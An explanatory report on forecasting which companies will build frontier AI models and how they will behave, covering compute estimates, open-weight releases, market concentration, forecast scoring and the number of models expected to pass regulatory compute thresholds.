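# Forecasting who will build frontier AI and how they will behave

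## Background: who builds frontier AI and what a forecast must cover

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small group of organisations builds them, mostly companies in the United States and China. Governments usually write rules for these models a year or more before the rules take effect, and in that time companies join the group, fall behind, merge, or change their minds about what they release for free. Anyone who drafts such a rule is therefore making a forecast, at least implicitly, about the developers it will apply to.

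A frontier model is at or near the highest capability, or the highest training compute, of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. A model can lose this status without changing, because others surpass it. The two criteria can also identify different models, since a developer may use a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model.

### Compute, and why it tracks capability

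A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers step by step until the model predicts its training text well. They do this through simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, not the number per second.

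People compare totals this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order above 10^25. Microsoft AI's keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at a trillion-fold in 15 years, which is twelve orders, or a little over sixfold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times (half an order) a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

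Many leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. According to Stanford HAI, one method that the research organisation Epoch AI uses is to calculate compute from a model's design and training data. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, counting only the parameters that the model uses for that token. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^13, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 30 trillion tokens, it would be about 1.9 × 10^25. Whether a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the model could therefore depend on the number of training tokens, which a developer can keep private.

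Epoch AI can also estimate compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of peak for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. When neither method is feasible, Epoch AI infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates help fill gaps, but they cannot then serve as evidence that compute predicts capability.

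Lawmakers care about compute because it predicts capability, at least roughly. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more text, and prediction errors fall smoothly and measurably as both grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The Microsoft AI keynote describes progress as "log linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute produces a roughly equal gain in capability. Microsoft sells computing, so it has an interest in that being true. The relation is also looser than the phrase suggests. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but comes close to it on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected. Compute is probably a better guide to who can afford to compete at the frontier than to which of two models is better.

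### Open and closed weights

A trained model's weights are a file. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, usually through an API (an interface by which other people's software sends requests to the model). Or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains, in AI the term mostly means open weights. Developers seldom release the training code as well. Of 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source training code. Some licences allow any use, while others forbid commercial use or attach conditions.

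Open weights matter to regulators mainly because publishing them is irreversible. A company can shut down an API the day it discovers a problem, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The published models are also not far behind the frontier, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### The developers in December 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says a handful of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems. High costs keep the number small. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

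The ranking within this handful of labs changes fast. In early September the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) moved it into second place. A forecaster who extrapolated from the September ranking would not have expected Google to rise so high.

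SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk conceded the company's next model, Grok 4.8, would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news summary, reports that some users have since received trial access to Grok 4.8.

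Release policies have been no more stable than rankings. Meta made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models, but its new model, *Muse Wonder* (2026), is proprietary and offered through an API. The larger version, Wonder Full, is also proprietary, though this does not settle Meta's future policy, as Diario TI's *Meta lanza Muse Wonder y limita Wonder Full a dos planes* notes. In August, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later, it launched Qwen4-Max Preview by subscription only, with no plan to release the weights (OhmyNews, *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*). By contrast, Amazon's earlier Nova models were proprietary, but on 1 December Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo with open weights.

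Two suppliers to the industry also make their own models. Nvidia, whose chips most of these developers use, gives away its Nemotron models. Microsoft, which depended on OpenAI's models for years, put its own reasoning model into public preview in August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Other developers include the neolabs, which are recently founded, investor-funded companies that put model research before products, and a few state-backed projects. Most of the open-weight entries in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* also reports the Moonshot and Mistral releases.

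| Developer | Home and kind | Recent leading model (2026) | Weights open? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | No | IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | No | IBTimes UK |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon (November) | No | Artificial Analysis |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder (October) | No | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.8 (trial, November) | No | HeadTopics |
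| Amazon | US | Ergo (December) | Yes | Amazon |
| Microsoft | US | MAI Thinking 1 (preview, August) | Hosted service | Microsoft AI |
| Nvidia | US, chip designer | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Yes | PYMNTS |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 (November) | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
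| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max Preview (November) | No | OhmyNews |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 (November) | Yes | PYMNTS |
| Thinking Machines | US, neolab | Inkling 2 Small | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
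| Reflection | US, neolab | Beam 1.0 | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Institute of Foundation Models | UAE, state-backed | K2 Horizon 375B | Yes | Artificial Analysis |

Several companies with a "No" also publish smaller models, such as Google's Gemma. A table of released models also omits any lab that releases nothing. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a neolab that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its founding that it would ship no product before superintelligence.

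Not everyone in the table is a frontier developer, and the number who are depends heavily on the cutoff. On the main index of Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 and the next open-weight model, Tencent's Hy4, scores 35. Beam 1.0 and K2 Horizon score 18. A cutoff of 40 includes one open-weight developer from that list, and a cutoff of 30 includes seven.

The choice of test matters as much as the cutoff. Amazon describes Ergo as a frontier open-weights model and reports that it scores 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Ergo scores 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scores 85.3. Two careful forecasters could disagree about whether Amazon joined the frontier in December 2026.

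### Many firms, two countries

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain with data to July 2026, measures how concentrated this industry is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to review mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's share of the total, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

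Akimitsu reports a concentration index of about 490 for frontier models by developer in 2025, equivalent to some twenty developers with equal shares. Grouped by the developer's country, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8.

Both results can hold at once because the index depends on whether one groups the models by firm or by country. Suppose twenty firms each make 5% of the models. The firm index is 20 × 0.05² × 10,000 = 500. If ten of the firms are American and ten are Chinese, the country index is 2 × 0.5² × 10,000 = 5,000. Two governments then have authority over the whole industry, even though no single firm dominates it.

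The 2026 figure needs care because it rests on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the leader to the runner-up would lower the index to about 5,200. The figure for 2025, the last complete year, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone put the country index at about 4,040. Concentration by country therefore rose after 2023, though perhaps less steeply than the headline comparison suggests.

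The choice of which models to count affects the result more than the calculation does. A list of 164 frontier models in one year includes developers far beyond the handful at the very top, and it gives a minor release the same weight as the largest training run. Stanford HAI also uses Epoch AI's data but counts only "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or citations. By that count, the United States leads China 50 to 30 in 2025. The same report's tallies by organisation (OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, and so on down to single models) give a developer index near 900, equivalent to about eleven equal developers instead of twenty. Anyone who quotes a number of frontier developers should say which list it comes from.

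### Four forecasts and the decisions that rest on them

Regulators can use a forecast of the number of developers to decide where to set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. An agency with enough staff to examine five companies in depth needs to know whether the threshold will cover five or thirty. Forecasters can estimate the number from trends in compute and spending without naming the companies, and the estimate can be right even if every guess about particular companies is wrong.

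Knowing who builds frontier AI helps establish whom to monitor, which government can compel answers, and whether a rule that names a company will still reach the right target. Even a rule that names the right company can have unclear scope. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US Department of Homeland Security order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and note that its effect on models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's, or trained on their outputs, is unclear.

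Rules on publishing weights depend on a forecast of what developers will release. If every leading developer keeps its weights closed, a regulator can rely largely on controls at the API. If even one publishes its weights, the regulator has to get any testing done before publication and plan for copies that nobody can withdraw.

The last forecast concerns conduct, meaning what a developer does about testing, security, disclosure, release and pace, rather than what it says. Conduct determines how far regulators can rely on voluntary promises and how much they must spend on inspection and penalties. It also affects the quality of the other forecasts. Outsiders use parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration to estimate compute, but Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing these figures for several of their most resource-intensive models.

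Keeping the four separate makes it possible to combine them correctly. Suppose five established developers each have a 90% chance of being at the frontier in two years and, if there, a 10% chance of publishing their best weights. Five challengers each have a 30% chance of getting there and, if they do, an 80% chance of publishing. The expected number of frontier developers is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, mostly established firms. The expected number that publish is 0.45 + 1.2 = 1.65, mostly challengers. A regulator who studied only the developers most likely to be at the frontier would miss most of those expected to publish their weights.

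If the ten act independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (0.91^5 × 0.76^5), or about 84%. But they may not act independently. Brand and Lambert also report that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad. They think the reaction to the proposal is overblown, since the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but the proposal shows how one decision could bind many developers. If all five challengers were in one country and its government forbade publication, the 84% would fall to 38%.

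## Defining the forecast and checking it against past ones

A forecast that someone can check later needs a named company, a measurement, a date and a source that will settle whether it was right. The question "Who will build frontier AI?" is too vague for any answer to be right or wrong. In October 2026, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found the same problem with the question of who will "win" AI in 2027. No leading lab had defined winning, and different labs could lead in benchmarks, paying users and use inside companies.

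### Four definitions and one company

The simplest test is whether a company has trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. Legislators write compute thresholds the same way. But a company that passes once qualifies permanently, so the number of qualifying companies can only grow. A threshold set relative to the largest training run, such as a tenth of its compute, keeps the group selective as runs grow, though the forecaster then needs good compute estimates for two models instead of one.

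Developers can be ranked on a capability index, which measures how well their models perform, regardless of compute. Epoch AI builds one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by fitting scores from many benchmarks to a single scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

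Legal status, meaning whether a law, order or regulator's list covers the company, is often the easiest to look up. But nobody can word the forecast question precisely until the rule exists, and a legislature can change the answer by amending the rule.

DeepSeek shows how much the choice matters. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table uses Grok 4 as a stand-in for the largest run.

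| Definition | Question | Answer for DeepSeek, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute compute | Has it trained a model above 10^25 FLOP? | Apparently not, by 3% |
| Distance from the largest run | Has it used at least a tenth of Grok 4's compute? | No, about a fiftieth |
| Rank, top five | Is it among the five best developers on the ECI? | No, it is ninth |
| Rank, top ten | Is it among the ten best? | Yes |
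| Legal status | Does a US government order restrict it by name? | Yes, in federal civilian procurement |

The first answer is the least certain. If the true figure is as likely to lie above Epoch's estimate as below it, the chance that V4-Pro exceeded 10^25 FLOP is just under one half. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by asking what Epoch's database will show on a given date. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends partly on Epoch's methods.

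### Wording that decides the answer

Even when a forecast names an index, its outcome can be disputed, because the index's past values can change. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so new results shift the scores of old models, and it includes a model only once it has at least four benchmark results. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Google led at the end of 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.03. In the version of 1 September 2026, OpenAI led at the end of 2025 instead. Epoch had added GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07, and GPT-5.2 itself, now at 153.31, was also ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, now at 153.06. Two opposite forecasts of who would lead at the end of 2025 could therefore each be scored as correct, depending on which version was used.

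Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have had to settle many such details because money depends on them. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, an exact tie goes to the company whose name comes first alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. If the leaderboard is offline on the day, the market resolves once it is back online.

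Kalshi, another exchange, runs a market on which company will lead the LiveBench coding ranking at the end of 2026. All nine of its contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company comes first, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August. That outcome was plausible at the time, since Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth with a model it had fine-tuned from Moonshot's Kimi K3, four places above Kimi K3. Whoever writes such a question also has to decide in advance whether the developer of a fine-tuned model is the company that fine-tuned it or the company that made the original.

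The verb in a forecasting question can also be ambiguous. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of 2025. When the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, as Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes. A question about whether a developer will "release" a frontier model has the same weakness, since developers often begin with a preview for selected users.

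Whether the probabilities should add up to 100% depends on the question's wording. They should if the question is which company will be first *on* 31 December, because only one can be. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* counts every company that is first at some point *by* that date, so its prices for fourteen companies can add up to 250% without contradiction. Those prices still deserve little weight, because traders had put only $14,247 into the whole market and nobody had traded at Alibaba's price of 9%.

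A question that removes most of these ambiguities might read: "On 31 December 2027, will Moonshot AI, or any company that then controls it, be among the five developers with the highest ECI scores? Count each developer's best model that was publicly available by that date, credit fine-tuned models to the company that trained the original, and use the first data that Epoch AI publishes after 31 January 2028." The extra month gives Epoch time to collect benchmark results for models released in December.

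### Scoring, and the forecast to beat

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

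Squaring the error means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because a higher score means more error.

A forecast's score means little without a comparison, and the natural one is the persistence baseline, which predicts the same developers as last year. Making that prediction takes no knowledge of the industry, so an expert who cannot beat it has added nothing. The table below ranks each developer by its best model's score on the ECI. It uses Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, so the last column covers only the first eight months of that year.

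| Place | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| 2 | Anthropic | Google | Google | OpenAI |
| 3 | Mistral | Anthropic | Anthropic | Moonshot |
| 4 | 01.AI | DeepSeek | xAI | Google |
| 5 | Google | Microsoft | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
| Newcomers | | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The persistence forecast got 10 of 15 places right. Nine of those were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which stayed in the top five every time. The companies in the other two places stayed only once in six chances, when DeepSeek remained in the top five at the end of 2025. This split was harder to see at the time. At the end of 2023 Google was fifth, behind Mistral and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, and a forecaster might reasonably have expected Google to drop out instead of them.

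Some of the turnover is also measurement noise. In all four columns, fifth and sixth place were less than 0.4 points apart, while the 90% intervals around individual scores are usually several points wide. Microsoft beat xAI to fifth place in 2024 by 0.3 points, and Alibaba did the same in August 2026.

The number of developers near the best score has grown, but a top-five question cannot detect this because its answer always contains five names. Seven ECI points are about half a year of progress at the recent rate. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI, whose o1 model had the best score, was within seven points of the top. A year later three developers were, and by August 2026 six were, with DeepSeek and Meta each missing the cutoff by about 0.3 points.

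First place is less stable than the leading group, but counting changes of model exaggerates the difference. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Often a company was replacing its own model, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded GPT-5.2 Pro. In Epoch's September data, the leading company changed nine times, or about once every three months, and always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI led for roughly 80% of the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of August 2026. Predicting that the leader will stay the same has worked even better for countries, since Epoch AI reports that US developers have built every model to lead the index since 2023.

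The same data can show how to score a forecast of the whole group. For each of the ten highest-scoring developers at the end of 2025, the question is whether it will be in the top five in August 2026. A strict persistence forecast gives 100% to the five incumbents and 0% to Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Mistral and Meta. It is wrong about xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so its Brier score is 4/10 = 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

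A less confident forecaster might give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 90% each, xAI and DeepSeek 40% each, and the five challengers 30% each, which still adds up to five places. The squared errors are 3 × 0.01 for the three leaders, 2 × 0.16 for the two that fell out, 2 × 0.49 for the two that got in and 3 × 0.09 for the rest. They sum to 1.60, and dividing by the ten companies gives a score of 0.16. This forecaster also didn't expect Moonshot and Alibaba to get in, but didn't rule it out. The list of companies has to be fixed beforehand, because adding ten companies that have no chance, at 0% each, would halve both scores without making either forecast better.

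### How published forecasts have done

At the end of 2024 the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital named five "finalists" in the race to build the biggest models: Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon/Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It chose companies that had roughly matched GPT-4, and listed Inflection, Adept and Character as dropouts. A year later, four of the five finalists were in the ECI's top five. DeepSeek was the other company there, and Meta was tenth after its disappointing Llama 4. By August 2026, three of Sequoia's finalists were still in the top five.

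Sequoia's forecast did exactly as well as assuming that the top five would stay the same. Of the ECI's top five at the end of 2024, four were also still in the leading group after one year and three in August 2026. Sequoia was right about the dropouts, none of which has returned to the leading group. Its larger error was to leave out every Chinese company. DeepSeek-V3, released that same December, already scored higher on the index than any model from Meta or xAI.

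*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, based its forecast on hardware. It put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024, $7–11 billion in 2025 and $35–45 billion in 2026, when the system would need 400,000 chips and a gigawatt of power. Construction takes about a year, so a company that had not started building by mid-2025 would probably not have such a system in 2026. The essay concluded that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have enough compute, that Anthropic, Meta and xAI plausibly would, and that no other company was in contention.

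This may well have been right as a forecast of compute, but it was a much weaker guide to who would have the best models. Anthropic, one of the doubtful cases, led the ECI in August 2026, and Moonshot and Alibaba, which were not on the list, were third and fifth. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, its January 2026 model, with only about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Predicting the best models from the largest budgets assumes that nobody will come close with far less compute, which was not true in 2026.

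In early 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch asked which lab would lead at the end of the year. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five US labs from 1 (best) to 5 on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank at 2.0, ahead of Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The author still predicted that Anthropic would lead, because they thought talent and research automation matter more than the other factors. Anthropic ranks first only if those two factors get at least 1.75 times the weight of the others, so the forecast depends more on that judgement than on the rankings.

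The choice looks good so far, since Anthropic led the ECI in August and the Artificial Analysis index in November. But FutureSearch defined its target as the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed", and Google is ahead on another well-known ranking. The forecast also had no probability, so nobody can calculate its Brier score.

### Prediction markets

That other ranking is Arena, which most of the large markets use to decide the winner. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had Google's models in the first three places, followed by Meta's and Anthropic's. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although Artificial Analysis had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second that month. Arena measures which answers people prefer in everyday chat, so a regulator worried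 about dangerous capabilities would need a different measure. Its ranks are also imprecise. In another Arena listing, an OpenAI model in 23rd place had a plausible range from 12th to 31st.

Market prices have followed the current leaderboard. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that on 14 August, Kalshi traders gave Anthropic a 66.2% chance of finishing 2026 on top, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, which left about 10% for everyone else, including Google. By October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month and Anthropic 23%, according to 商傳媒. If Google still leads Arena on 31 December, the August forecast for Anthropic will have a squared error of 0.662² = 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If Anthropic leads instead, the error will be 0.11.

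Final prices are a poor test of how well a market forecasts. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows Google at 99.9% after $31 million of trading, but at that price traders are mostly reading the answer off a leaderboard they can already see. A fair test would use prices from a fixed time before the deadline, such as six months, across many questions.

The coding contract shows why one result is not enough to judge a forecast, because a sensible forecast can still score badly. 商傳媒 reported that traders put Anthropic near 60% in August, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 36.7% and unlisted companies 9.5%. Most of the panel thought a new coding model from OpenAI could change the result. If Anthropic wins, the traders' squared error is 0.16 and the panel's is 0.42. If it loses, the traders' is 0.36 and the panel's is 0.12.

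### Expert panels and AI forecasters

Expert surveys have focused more on when AI will reach some capability than on who will build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes for checking anyone's calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). In the large survey it discusses, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer from one round to the next. Framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

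Forecasts about developers are easier to check because the questions resolve within a year or two. A standing panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), could put the same top-five question to its members every year and build a record. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, which are more useful to a decision-maker. For example, a panel could estimate Moonshot's chance of staying in the top five with and without tighter US chip controls.

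Asking an AI system is cheaper than convening a panel, but the evidence so far gives reason to check its forecasts against a baseline first. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether particular advances would happen by a given date. The models were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Yet GPT-5.4 chose the correct technical route from four options 79% of the time. The models could recognise a plausible route to a discovery but could not tell whether anyone would complete it in time.

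This does not show that AI systems forecast developers badly. Whether a drug mechanism will work in mice by December is a very different question from whether Google will stay in the top five, which has a track record to start from. The six models are also old now, and some were already old when Wu and colleagues tested them. The gap between explaining and predicting does carry over. An AI system, like a human analyst, can write a persuasive account of why a company will lead, and a forecaster should trust the system only after its forecasts have beaten softened persistence on questions whose answers it could not have seen.

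## Estimating how many models and developers will pass a compute threshold

The number of models that will pass a compute threshold depends mostly on how much computing the world does and how unevenly it is divided among developers. Two research teams published forecasts of this number in spring 2025, but neither estimated how many developers will pass a threshold.

### Working down from the world's computing power

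*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts with the total amount of AI computing in the world, which it projects will grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. It assumes that developers use 40% of this computing to train models that they release, falling to 30% in later years.

Kumar and Manning next set the size of the largest training run using the largest model share, which is the fraction of a year's total training compute for released models that goes into the largest one. Because nobody knows what this share will be, they run the calculation many times with values between 0.05 and 0.50. They then spread the remaining compute over smaller models, using a rule fitted to past data, and count the models above each threshold.

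Suppose the total in one year is 10^28 FLOP, so 4 × 10^27 goes into released models. If the largest run's share of that is 0.05, it uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and leaves 3.8 × 10^27 for the other models. If its share is 0.50, it is ten times bigger and leaves 2 × 10^27 for the others. A higher share therefore means a more powerful leading model and fewer models close to it.

Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They expect 81 above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 45 to 148. They expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay nearly constant, at 14 to 16 a year.

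### A formula for the count

A simplified version of this calculation shows why the near-frontier count is so stable. Let M be the compute of the year's largest run, s the largest model share and T the threshold. The year's total training compute is then M/s.

Assume that developers spread this compute evenly over model size. This means, for example, that all the models between 1 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP together use as much compute as all those between 4 and 5 × 10^26. Sizes run from zero to M, so each unit of size gets (M/s)/M = 1/s of compute. A model of size m uses m of it, so a narrow band of sizes of width dm contains dm/(s × m) models. Adding up the bands from T to M gives

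number of models above T = ln(M/T) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table takes M from Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. It then lets M grow fivefold in a year, which is the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models since 2020.

| New models in the year | s = 0.05 | s = 0.20 | s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, M = 5 × 10^26 | 78 | 20 | 8 |
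| Above 10^25 FLOP, a year later | 110 | 28 | 11 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, M = 5 × 10^26 | 32 | 8 | 3 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, a year later | 64 | 16 | 6 |
| Above M/10, either year | 46 | 12 | 5 |

With a fixed threshold, M/T grows every year. At a share of 0.20, each fivefold increase in M adds ln(5)/0.20, or about 8, to the number of new models per year. The number of new models above 10^26 FLOP is then 8, 16 and 24 in successive years, for a running total of 8, 24 and 48. With a threshold of M/10, M/T is always 10, so the number of new models per year depends only on the share. Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year correspond to a share of about 0.15.

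Because of the logarithm, a large error in the compute forecast causes a much smaller error in the count. The growth rate of 4.1 already looks high, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. Starting from Grok 4, three years of growth at 4.1 instead of 2.6 would make the largest run almost four times bigger. At a share of 0.20, that raises the third year's count above 10^25 FLOP only from 34 to 41.

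The 40% of compute assigned to training released models may also be too high. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Halving that 40% would lower the count by about 3.5 models a year. Halving the largest model share from 0.20 to 0.10, with M unchanged, would double every count.

The number of models near the frontier is stable only while the largest training run's share of total compute is stable. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the total only 2.6 times, that share nearly doubles in a year, and the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest falls from 15 to 8. This can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed one. Epoch AI has also pointed out that the top labs' compute has been able to grow faster than the world's because others still use much of the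 total, but that once the labs hold a much larger part, their growth will depend more directly on chip production.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts by estimating the size of the largest training run from three of its six inputs: the money invested in the computing cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and how long training lasts. For example, $3 billion at the start of 2025 would buy about 83,000 H100 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, these chips would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26.

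The other inputs are the number of notable models per year, the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest. Epoch AI adjusts that distribution to match the number of models above the one-tenth mark, draws the year's models from it at random, and counts how many exceed the threshold. It varies three of the inputs between scenarios.

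| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is much less likely than the median one. Training all of its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while most forecasts of total AI power demand for that year centre on about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. It had already cut the cost of the scenario's largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because the original version needed even more power.

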